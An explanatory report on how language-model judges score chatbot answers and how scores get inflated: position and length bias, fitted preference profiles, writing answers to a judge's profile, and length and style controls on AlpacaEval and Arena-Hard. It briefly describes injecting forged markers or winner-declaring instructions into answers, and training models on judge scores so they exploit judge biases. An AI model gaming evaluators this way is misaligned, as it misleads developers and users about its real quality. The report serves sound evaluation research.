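# Inflating evaluation scores by targeting the qualities that language-model judges favor

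## How do language-model judges score answers, and when is a score inflated?

A language-model judge is a language model that scores another model's answer or picks the better of two answers. Developers rely on judges because most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test but not a travel post about Hawaii, and human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice, and later benchmarks largely follow its procedures.

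The score is a proxy, usually for human preference. It is inflated when it rises more than human preference does.

A judge can disagree with people about which answer is better, with the facts, or with another judge, and studies often fail to separate these kinds of disagreement. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 endorsed a bookshop bill of $295 when the correct total was $280, although it calculated the total correctly when given the question alone. Ayyagari (2026) found in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that average scores on one benchmark moved by about two points out of ten depending on which model did the judging. Agreement of one kind doesn't guarantee the others, because two judges can share a preference that people don't have, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

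### One question, judged twice

Judges work in two main formats. In single-answer rating, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a number, commonly from 1 to 10. In pairwise choice, it receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Rating requires fewer judgments when many models are compared, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But it is worse at distinguishing answers of similar quality, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

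One of their examples illustrates the pairwise format. The question is about business etiquette norms in Japan. We can treat GPT-3.5's answer as the baseline, the fixed point of comparison, and the answer from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as the candidate. Both are bulleted lists that cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. GPT-4 is the judge. Its instructions are to choose impartially, weighing helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the length and order of the answers. It must write a short comparison and finish with a letter: A, B, or C for a tie.

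When the baseline answer was listed first, GPT-4 chose it. Its explanation was that the baseline was more detailed and covered topics the other answer lacked, such as dress code and language. When the experimenters swapped the order, GPT-4 chose the candidate answer, and its explanation was again that the winner was more detailed, this time for its advice on titles and eye contact.

Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, so they score this question as a tie. Such inconsistency was common at the time. When they gave judges pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. Other evaluators put the answers in random order so that the errors cancel over many questions. Both remedies address only position bias. GPT-4 cited detail as its reason both times, and a judge that gives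 detail too much weight will do so in either order.

The verdicts then become a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the candidate's answer to the baseline's. By the usual convention a win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. A candidate with 300 wins, 60 ties and 140 losses on 500 questions has a win rate of (300 + 30) / 500, or 66%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

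$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\,[f(z_m, z_b, x)]$$

where *x* is a question, *z* with subscript *m* or *b* is the answer of the candidate or the baseline, and *f* is the judge's verdict, or its probability of preferring the candidate. A baseline set against itself scores 50%.

A win rate therefore means little unless the baseline is named. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as the baseline. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on roughly 500 of 750 questions, so two thirds of the test did not help distinguish the other models.

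### The three standard benchmarks

Most of the research on inflated scores uses AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto or MT-Bench. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, a software library that runs all three, list their original settings:

| Benchmark | Questions | What the judge returns | Original baseline | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | probability of preferring the candidate | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
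| Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 | 500 | five-level verdict, in both orders | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0 | 750 | five-level verdict | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | rating from 1 to 10 | none needed | GPT-4 |

AlpacaEval's questions imitate what visitors typed into the demo of an early chatbot. MT-Bench has ten handwritten questions in each of eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. Arena-Hard-Auto draws on Chatbot Arena, later LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a model select the specific and difficult questions from 200,000 asked on the site. Researchers usually compare the results of all three benchmarks with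 Chatbot Arena's rankings, which reflect human votes.

All three are still in use. Ayyagari, writing in September 2026, chose them because so much published work on training chat models reports them. MT-Bench scores have the least room to rise, with a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge in that study giving an average of 9.58 out of 10. Researchers now often replace the original judges with newer ones, and the choice affects how models rank. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari's Gemini and Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs, although a length cap that cut off some answers makes those figures less certain.

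### Why judges came to be trusted

The main argument for using language-model judges is that they agree with people. Zheng and colleagues took answers from six models to the 80 MT-Bench questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students. On the first turn of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result did much to establish the method, which also costs far less than human raters.

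The 85% figure excludes ties, which in this study include comparisons where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. This removes about a third of the votes. When they are included, GPT-4 agrees with an expert 66% of the time, and two experts agree with each other 63% of the time. The six models also varied widely in ability, from GPT-4 to a LLaMA model with no chat training. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates, and agreement approached 100% only as the gap between win rates widened.

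Today's leading models are closer in quality, and recent measurements of agreement are much lower. Lushtaku and colleagues compared prompted judges with the votes of LMArena visitors on English questions, using Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17. The 2023 result would be roughly 0.7 on that scale without ties and 0.5 with them. The researchers did little better than the judges when they re-judged 200 questions in French and English themselves, scoring 0.2.

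Arena-Hard's overall ranking of models also agrees less with Chatbot Arena's than it once did. In 2024 Li and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.80 between the two rankings of 20 models, meaning they put about 90% of model pairs in the same order. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used 22 newer models, the second version of Arena-Hard and DeepSeek-V3 as judge, and found an average correlation of 0.48, or about 74% of pairs in the same order. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the drop to a single cause, but the narrower gaps between models probably contributed.

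Judges still do well when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge and human raters decided only whether a response committed a stated violation. The judge agreed with the raters 86.7% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Most of the benchmarks' questions are much looser, such as which of two decent essays is better.

A judge can also score consistently and still disagree with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges rated 300 answers three times each. The judges gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34. The study is small and the answers came from a very weak model, but the distinction between consistency and agreement with humans applies to any judge.

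Even a high rate of agreement with people would be weak evidence that a judge can reliably score answers tuned to it. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 80 of 100 pairs because the better model also happens to write more. A judge that only counted words would agree with people 80% of the time, about as often as Zheng and colleagues' experts agreed with each other. If someone then padded every candidate answer until it was longer than the baseline's, the judge would give the candidate a 100% win rate, while people would vote for it no more often than before, and perhaps less. The original 80% was accurate, but it was measured on answers that nobody had written with the judge in mind.

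AlpacaEval's designers at first left the judge's length and style biases uncorrected because people in their data had similar biases. Dubois and colleagues report that once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed. They responded with length control, a statistical correction for differences in answer length. This is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

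### Measuring the inflation

To find out how much of a rise is inflation, one needs human votes on the same answers that the judge scored, before and after the change. The unmatched gain is the rise in the judge's win rate minus the rise in the human win rate:

$$\text{unmatched gain} = (J_{\text{after}} - J_{\text{before}}) - (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose a developer rewrites a model's answers to 500 questions and compares both versions with the same baseline. The win rate rises from 40% to 58% with the judge and from 44% to 49% with human voters. The unmatched gain is the judge's 18-point increase minus the human voters' 5-point increase, or 13 points. The judge's initial win rate was 4 points lower than the human voters', but this doesn't affect the result because a constant difference between them cancels out.

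The unmatched gain is noisy because it combines four win rates. With 500 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and if the four were independent, the unmatched gain would have a standard error of about 4.5. A 13-point gain would be clearly distinguishable from noise, but a 5-point gain would not. Putting the same questions to the judge and to people, before and after, usually reduces the error somewhat. The definition also treats human preference as the standard. If the new answers fix an error that the judge notices but the voters miss, the gain is unmatched but deserved, and only a separate check of correctness can reveal that.

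### Three ways to raise a score

The simplest way to raise a judge's score is to write better answers. When the bookshop bill comes to the correct $280 and the code runs, the judge and people both prefer the new answers, so the unmatched gain is close to zero.

Another way to inflate a score is to give answers more of what the judge overvalues. Zheng and colleagues tested a crude version of this. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. An answer on molecular biology, for example, explained transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. The test included no human votes, so it can't measure how much the judges' scores rose beyond people's ratings, but few readers would probably want the list twice.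 Such an answer contains nothing hidden or forged. The judge reads it as an answer and overvalues one of its properties. This is the kind of inflation that matters here, and it can happen without any intent to deceive, because a developer who keeps whichever version scores best will drift towards it.

The remaining way to inflate a score is to confuse the judge about what it is reading. A judge's prompt is one long text, with markers showing where each answer begins and ends. An answer can contain a forged marker or a line instructing the judge to declare it the winner. This is closer to tampering with the prompt than to appealing to the judge's preferences, so it is at the edge of this report's subject. Some cases could belong to either category. Ayyagari cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) in which superficial artifacts in a text reversed safety judges' verdicts although the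 substance stayed the same.

Inflated scores most directly benefit developers with a model to publicise. Model releases and papers on new training methods rely on leaderboards scored by language-model judges, and Ayyagari notes that authors present a 1.2-point improvement as a finding. The makers of AlpacaEval advise against replacing human evaluation with it in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model, partly because it may favour style over factual accuracy.

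Training can also inflate scores when the judge's score serves as the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way took second place on both halves of Arena-Hard v2.0. Nobody has to know what the judge overvalues, because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the judge scored it correctly.

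## Can a judge's preferences be measured and then written to, and do people prefer the result?

If a judge keeps picking the longer of two answers, whatever else differs between them, the judge favors length. With enough choices, a regression can estimate how much weight the judge gives to length and to other properties, and the list of these weights is a preference profile. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, estimated profiles for people and for 32 language models, then instructed chatbots to write answers that matched them. (This is a different Li from the one who led the work on Arena-Hard.) The two judges they targeted, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, are now retired, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to current judges, but researchers were still using the regression method in 2026.

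### Estimating a profile

Li and colleagues sampled 5,240 answer pairs and their votes from Chatbot Arena's data, leaving out ties and longer conversations. The pairs covered ten kinds of request, such as code, advice and creative writing, plus a separate group of 400 unsafe requests. The 32 models judged the same pairs. The researchers asked them only which response better addressed the user's query, and averaged each model's probabilities over both orders of the responses to cancel position bias.

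They also defined 29 properties to describe how the two answers in a pair differed. Most are general, such as clarity, friendliness, formatting, length and whether the answer admits its limits. Five apply only to certain requests, such as whether the answer supports an opinion the user has stated. Three count minor, moderate and severe errors. A program counted words, and GPT-4-Turbo assessed everything else, usually on a scale from 0 to 3. For each property, the pair receives +1 if answer A has more of it than answer B, -1 if less, and 0 if equal. Length counts as different only when the shorter answer has fewer than 70% of the longer one's words.

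One user, for example, wanted an itinerary for a Saturday in Paris with no museums and preferably vegan meals. Answer A was 102 words long. Answer B was 346 words long, included a museum, and twice sent the user to a restaurant that it wrongly described as a vegan bakery. This pair gets -1 for both length and rich information, because B has more of each. It gets +1 for clarity, satisfying the user's constraints, and each of the three error properties, which are scored higher for fewer errors. Politeness and formatting get 0. The user voted for A. Comparing thousands of pairs with different combinations of these scores can show which differences mattered, which isn't possible from a single pair.

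The regression turns the codes into a probability:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{29} \alpha_i \varphi_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here φᵢ is the code for property *i*, and αᵢ is the weight the evaluator gives it. Li and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each evaluator and each kind of request. Their version is Bayesian, which means it starts by treating every weight as probably near zero and moves it away only as far as the data support. Otherwise, a property that rarely differs between answers could get a large weight by chance.

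If two answers differ in only one property, the sum has one term, and σ(α) is the probability that the evaluator picks the answer with more of that property. Li and colleagues call this probability the degree of preference. A value of 50% means indifference, and a lower value means dislike of the property.

Take "no severe errors". Averaged over the kinds of request, its degree of preference is 76.19% for GPT-4-Turbo and 62.86% for people. Inverting σ recovers the approximate weights:

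$$\alpha_{\text{GPT-4-Turbo}} = \ln\frac{0.7619}{0.2381} = \ln 3.20 \approx 1.16$$

$$\alpha_{\text{people}} = \ln\frac{0.6286}{0.3714} = \ln 1.69 \approx 0.53$$

When two answers are otherwise equal, GPT-4-Turbo favors the one with fewer severe errors about 76% of the time, and people favor it about 63% of the time. The divergence profile lists this difference between a judge and people, here 13 percentage points, for every property.

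When properties compete, the weights are more informative than the percentages. Suppose the more accurate answer is also duller, and both evaluators give liveliness a weight of 0.4. GPT-4-Turbo would then choose the more accurate answer with probability σ(1.16 - 0.4), or 68%, while people would choose it with probability σ(0.53 - 0.4), or 53%.

Part of that 13-point difference probably comes from how the researchers measured errors. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the errors and also served as a judge, so the labels contain the errors that GPT-4-Turbo tends to notice. A human voter may react to a mistake that the labels omit, or overlook one that they include, and either will move the estimated weight that people give to errors closer to zero. Four of the paper's authors checked a sample and accepted the full list of errors for 75 of 100 answers.

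The rest of the profile also mixes agreement and disagreement. People gave almost no weight to moderate errors (52.45%), while GPT-4-Turbo gave them some (58.00%). People voted against answers that admitted limits and for answers that supported their stated opinions. GPT-4-Turbo put more weight on clarity and harmlessness than people did. For creative writing and everyday tasks, though, the two had the same top three properties: novelty, no severe errors and satisfying the user's constraints. The fitted weights reproduced about 87% of GPT-4-Turbo's choices and 78% of people's. The figure for people is probably lower because their votes pool many visitors with different tastes.

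Someone who can't measure a particular judge's preferences might still guess them reasonably well, because Li and colleagues found that open models of similar size had similar preferences. The average correlation between preference profiles was 0.83 among models below 14 billion parameters and 0.88 among those above 30 billion, but 0.74 between the two groups. Belonging to the same model series made almost no difference. GPT-4-Turbo's profile, however, was unlike those of most other models.

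### Writing to the profile

To test whether a profile could raise a score, Li and colleagues gave four chatbots a system message, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. The message called for answers with either the evaluator's three most preferred properties for that kind of request or the three least preferred. The chatbots then answered AlpacaEval 2.0's 805 questions, and each judge compared the answers with GPT-4-Turbo's plain answers. Two human raters did the same for 80 of the questions. The win rates, in percent, were as follows.

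| Model writing the answers | Instruction | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | none | 42.71 | 13.87 | 35.00 |
| | top three | 55.59 | 13.30 | 38.75 |
| | last three | 39.51 | 8.77 | 32.50 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | none | 17.08 | 10.32 | 28.75 |
| | top three | 31.55 | 11.03 | 28.75 |
| | last three | 15.06 | 9.90 | 23.75 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | none | 13.66 | 9.18 | 23.75 |
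| | top three | 42.49 | 11.94 | 25.00 |
| | last three | 12.97 | 6.06 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | none | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| | top three | 81.94 | 50.76 | 50.00 |
| | last three | 52.04 | 22.08 | 35.00 |

The win rate rose most when GPT-4-Turbo wrote the answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged them. A few lines of instruction raised it from 50.00% to 81.94% against answers GPT-4-Turbo wrote without the instruction. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers went from losing to GPT-4-Turbo's about six times in seven to being nearly even with them. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the average rise across the four models was 22 percentage points.

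With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the average rise was 0.9 points. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers gained 0.76 points, less than the standard error, which can be as high as 1.8 points with 805 questions. LLaMA's answers scored slightly lower than before.

The last-three instructions showed the opposite pattern, lowering the score of GPT-4-Turbo's answers from 50.00% to 22.08% when GPT-4-Turbo judged but leaving it at 52.04% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. So scores from the GPT-4-Turbo judge were hard to raise and easy to lower, and the reverse was true for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

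Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo was easier to influence because it reasoned less well. The contents of the profiles may matter too. "No severe errors" is first on GPT-4-Turbo's list for eight of the eleven groups of requests, and a system message can't make a chatbot know more than it does. The bottom of the list includes informal expressions, attempts to persuade and admissions of limits, which any chatbot can add on demand. If the contents do matter, a profile is most useful for inflating a score when its top entries are easy to produce.

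The effect also carried over to MT-Bench's single-answer ratings, where the top-three instructions raised every model's first-turn rating by 0.08 to 0.37 points. The gains were modest, but they appeared even though the researchers had estimated the profiles from pairwise choices with a much shorter prompt. The preferences therefore belong at least partly to the judge model rather than to the wording of one prompt.

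In a second test, Li and colleagues trained two versions of Alpaca, an early and fairly weak open chatbot. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other. The fitted regression was used to label the preferred answer in about 4,000 pairs, so the training signal contained only what the profile had captured. To train against the profile, the researchers reversed the labels.

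Training towards the profile raised the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca's win rate from 6.52% to 17.34% with the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge and from 3.08% to 4.10% with the GPT-4-Turbo judge. The 13-billion-parameter version gained less, 3.05 and 0.44 points respectively. Training against the profile lowered every score on both benchmarks. No human rated these answers. Some of the rise may well reflect better answers, because a weak chatbot has plenty of room to improve and the profiles reward accuracy among other things.

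### What the human ratings can show

With judge-tuned answers, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate rose by 32 points with one judge and did not change with people. These results show a 32-point gain that people did not share only if the judge and the people saw the same answers, and they probably did not.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* seems to use a separate set of answers for each column of its results. Answers in the GPT-3.5-Turbo column would follow GPT-3.5-Turbo's profile, and those in the human column would follow people's profile. Li and colleagues write that the system messages followed the top or last three properties of "the judge", refer to the properties of "different judges" in the results caption, and call the two raters human judges. Their conclusion that the manipulation still works on human judges, though less strongly, also fits this reading. However, they never state it outright,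 and the description of the paper's public code repository covers the annotation prompts without mentioning these system messages.

If the reading is correct, the human column shows only how people respond to answers written for people, so it provides no evidence about how they respond to answers written for a judge. We can still compare how much each evaluator's score rises when answers are written to that evaluator's own profile, and on this measure people look much more like GPT-4-Turbo than like GPT-3.5-Turbo.

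Even that comparison is rough, because the sample is small. With 80 questions, one question is worth 1.25 points. LLaMA's gain of 3.75 points with people amounts to three questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain to one, and the other two models gained none. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{80}} \approx 0.056$$

or 5.6 points. GPT-4-Turbo's plain answers are the baseline, so only the tuned win rate adds error in that row. The 95% interval around its change of zero runs from about -11 to +11 points. For LLaMA both win rates are estimates, and the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 points if they are independent.

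Across the four models, the average rise is 1.25 points, with a standard error of about 3.4, again assuming independence. That is consistent with a small real benefit, but not with a rise as large as the one seen with the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge. The standard error accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions, not from the choice of raters. Both raters were among the paper's authors and knew what the experiment was for, and two people are a small sample of human preferences.

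The falls are clearer, as both are well beyond what sampling error would produce. With the last-three instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo won 3 of the 80 human comparisons instead of 19, and GPT-4-Turbo won 28 instead of the 40 expected if it were compared with itself. People evidently noticed when answers got worse. Admitting limits is near the bottom of the human profile for most kinds of request, and an instruction to do so could easily spoil an otherwise good answer.

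In the rows without any instruction, judges and people rated the same chatbots' plain answers, although people saw only a tenth of them. The GPT-4-Turbo judge gave the three other models win rates against GPT-4-Turbo's own answers that were 15 to 21 points lower than those from the human raters. The judge and the human raters therefore disagreed substantially before any tuning, but this doesn't show that tuning raised the judge's scores without a matching gain in human ratings.

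### Profiles of newer judges

Later researchers have mostly worked on the measurement and have removed some of its weaknesses. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted the same type of regression to 21 judges, 87 properties and 50,013 pairs of answers. They had every judge compare each pair on each property, instead of relying on one model to label the answers. This separates two reasons for disagreement. One judge may rate answer A clearer while another doesn't, or both may rate it clearer but only one may prefer clearer answers.

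The second reason was common. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the property comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful. Agreement was much lower on correctness, at 66.0% for whether the final answer was right and 64.2% for factual accuracy. This is another reason to doubt any profile that takes its error labels from a single model.

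Cao and colleagues also found that a judge's profile is stable. Profiles estimated from separate halves of the data had a reliability of at least 0.91 for every judge in that analysis. Different judges' profiles correlated at only 0.61 on average. A developer could therefore measure a judge's profile once and use it on new questions, but answers written for that judge would only partly suit another.

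Some of the judges' disagreement with outside standards comes from the weights they give to each property. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's property comparisons and refitted only the weights to reference labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The labels mix human votes, AI preferences and choices supplied by benchmarks, so agreement with them only partly measures agreement with people. The mixture matters because the standards differ. Preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset with AI labels and less wordy in one with benchmark labels.

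Testing a fixed list of properties can only reveal preferences for properties that someone thought to include. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) uses an algorithm to generate the list instead. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, breaks down the difference between two answers into a few active features, and a language model then describes each feature in words. The judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the 27,734 pairs of answers came from three collections of human preferences.

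Some known biases reappeared. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both less favorable than people, by about six percentage points of predicted win rate, to answers that fulfilled harmful or inappropriate requests. Claude was also the only judge that disfavored answers that took a personal stance without mentioning the limits of an AI. Other biases were new. All three judges favored answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. People were also less averse than the judges to answers that framed a situation as a chance for growth and resilience instead of dwelling on emotions.

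*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tested, one property at a time, for statistically significant differences between what people and LLM judges reward. It found that people reward creativity and engaging writing more than judges do. It found no significant differences for technical questions, but that subset of the data had fewer examples, which made differences harder to detect.

These named properties explain only part of a judge's behavior. Wedgwood and colleagues measured prediction on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method that yielded the most describable features scored between 0.61 and 0.66. Features trained to predict the judges' choices scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of those 32 features had a description that held up. Asking a model to rate properties works better, and Cao and colleagues' 87 properties predicted about 82% of choices. A person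 writing instructions can't target the influences that remain undescribed, though training against the judge's score could.

### How far apart are the profiles of judges and people?

The evidence on distance is less alarming than the GPT-3.5-Turbo column would suggest. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, introduced a method called PROFILE, which uses simple counts in place of a regression. For each property, or factor, it takes the pairs in which the preferred answer has more of the factor (*C*), those in which it has less (*D*) and the ties (*T*), and computes

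$$\text{factor score} = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T}$$

A score near 1 means the preferred answer almost always has more of the factor. Ranking the factors by score shows each evaluator's priorities, and a Kendall correlation measures how closely two rankings agree.

When GPT-4o judged summaries of Reddit posts, its ranking of factors such as length by importance correlated with people's at 0.822, meaning it put about 91% of factor pairs in the same order. The match was poor when models wrote the summaries. Oh and colleagues asked each model to write summaries that deserved scores from 1 to 5 and looked at which factors changed as the intended score rose. The best correlation with people's ranking was 0.289, from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4o's was 0.156. Length was the top factor for GPT-4o and Gemini in all three tasks tested. It scored 0.978 in GPT-4o's summaries, so a higher intended score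 nearly always meant a longer summary. People cared most about whether the summary kept the post's intent and formality. The published version, *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), replaced one of the tasks with instruction-following and also found that models matched people less well when writing than when judging.

A chatbot told to aim for a high score may produce something that neither people nor a good judge would reward. Scores can be inflated even when the rank correlation is high, because two evaluators can put the factors in the same order while one gives the first factor twice as much weight as the other does, as happened with the severe-errors factor in Li and colleagues' data. PROFILE also scores each factor separately, so when longer summaries contain more facts, both factors get credit for the same choices. A regression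 is meant to divide the credit between them.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, measured the distance in units of the final score. Their data are reviews of papers submitted to the 2024 edition of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and not chatbot answers. Reviewers rate a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and then give an overall rating from 1 to 10. Kitch and Shah estimated the function *f* that turns the three ratings into the overall one, for people and for two models that had reviewed the same papers, and defined misalignment as the average squared difference:

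$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_{\text{human}}(x) - f_{\text{model}}(x))^2\big]$$

The misalignment was 0.971 for GPT-4o and 5.157 for Llama 3.1 70B. Taking square roots, GPT-4o's overall rating typically differed from people's by about 1 point for the same three ratings, and Llama's by about 2.3. The choice of judge evidently matters a great deal. But the measure also includes uniformly higher ratings. A model that rated every paper one point higher than people would have a misalignment of 1, and nobody could exploit that, because every paper would gain the same point. How far a writer can exploit a gap depends on its direction as well as its size.

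Kitch and Shah assume only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. They dropped the usual weighted sum because, as they prove, a linear fit can put the criteria in the wrong order of importance when an evaluator's true preferences are more complicated and some combinations of ratings are rare in the data. In their analysis of 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, raising one criterion by a point added about 0.4 points to the overall rating when the other two were poor and about 1.2 when they were good, so a single weight could not describe its effect. Li and colleagues' regression has the same limitation because it assumes that each property contributes independently of the rest. If language-model judges behave like those reviewers, adding a favored property will raise the scores of good answers more than those of bad ones, and the degree of preference will be only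 an average of these effects.

Writing to a judge's measured preferences also works on judges other than the two from early 2024. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) had a language model identify the concepts that separated chosen from rejected answers in eight domains, then used a regression to explain twelve sources of preference, including people and judges. When they guided a model's answers with the concepts that explained a judge's choices, that judge consistently preferred the results. This repeats the part of Li and colleagues' experiment that tested judges, but leaves open whether readers would prefer the results too. Calderon and colleagues also found that judges predicted people's choices better when prompted with the concepts that explained those choices.

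## How much do length and formatting add, and do statistical corrections remove the gain?

Length and formatting are the easiest judge preferences to target, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard now offer scores that statistically correct for them. In the tests so far, the corrections remove most of what a model gains from being told to write more. They can't correct for properties left out of the regression, and they sometimes lower an answer's score for detail that readers want.

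### What a one-line instruction can do

Dubois and colleagues gave six models AlpacaEval's questions three times: once with no added instruction, once with the instruction "Answer with as much detail as possible", and once with an instruction to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. Its own answers won 50.0% of comparisons with no added instruction, 64.3% with the verbose instruction and 22.9% with the concise one. The verbose instruction raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 18.3% that Mixtral, an open model, achieved with no added instruction.

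Some of the change in score is probably deserved. A longer answer may contain an example or a warning that the reader needs, and a model told to be brief may drop something important. Nobody collected human votes on these answers, so the experiment can't show how much people's opinions would have changed along with the judge's score.

The repeated-list test of Zheng and colleagues avoids this ambiguity because the added text contained nothing new. The repetition fooled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 on 21 of the 23 answers each, but GPT-4 on only two. All the judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they weren't choosing at random between equal answers. With only 23 answers, though, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. A judge that spots plain repetition may also still overvalue extra detail that looks informative, as GPT-4 Turbo perhaps did on AlpacaEval.

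Li and colleagues, who built Arena-Hard, varied formatting as well as length. They told three models to explain in as much detail as possible, to be chatty, to use as much markdown as possible, or to use no markdown. Markdown is the simple markup that chat windows display as headings, bold text and bullets. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. The last column applies style control, which estimates what the score would be if answers did not differ in length or formatting. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

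| Model | Instruction | Average tokens | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | none | 729 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| | detailed | 1,035 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| | chatty | 808 | 68.2 | 61.5 |
| | much markdown | 793 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| | no markdown | 574 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| | detailed | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| | chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
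| | much markdown | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| | no markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 323 | 23.1 | 33.2 |
| | detailed | 416 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| | chatty | 286 | 17.1 | 27.3 |
| | much markdown | 328 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
| | no markdown | 269 | 18.0 | 30.4 |

Before the correction, asking for detail raised every model's score, but only Llama's 9-point gain was well outside the benchmark's margin of error, which is usually about 2 points either way. Asking for more markdown did not help, and forbidding it lowered scores by 5 to 17 points. These models already format their answers a lot by default, and the judge seems to penalize missing formatting more than it rewards extra formatting. The unformatted answers were also 14% to 21% shorter, so forbidding markdown changed length as well as formatting.

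Gemini's chatty answers were longer than its plain ones but scored 10 points lower, so the judge doesn't simply reward length. Arena-Hard's judge prompt lists helpfulness, relevance and concision as criteria, and small talk probably fails at least one of them.

### How length control works

Length control starts from a counterfactual question: what would the win rate be if the candidate's answers were as long as the baseline's? Dubois and colleagues answer it in two steps. They first fit a logistic regression, a type of generalized linear model, to the judge's verdicts:

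$$P(\text{candidate preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{sd}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{question}}\Big)$$

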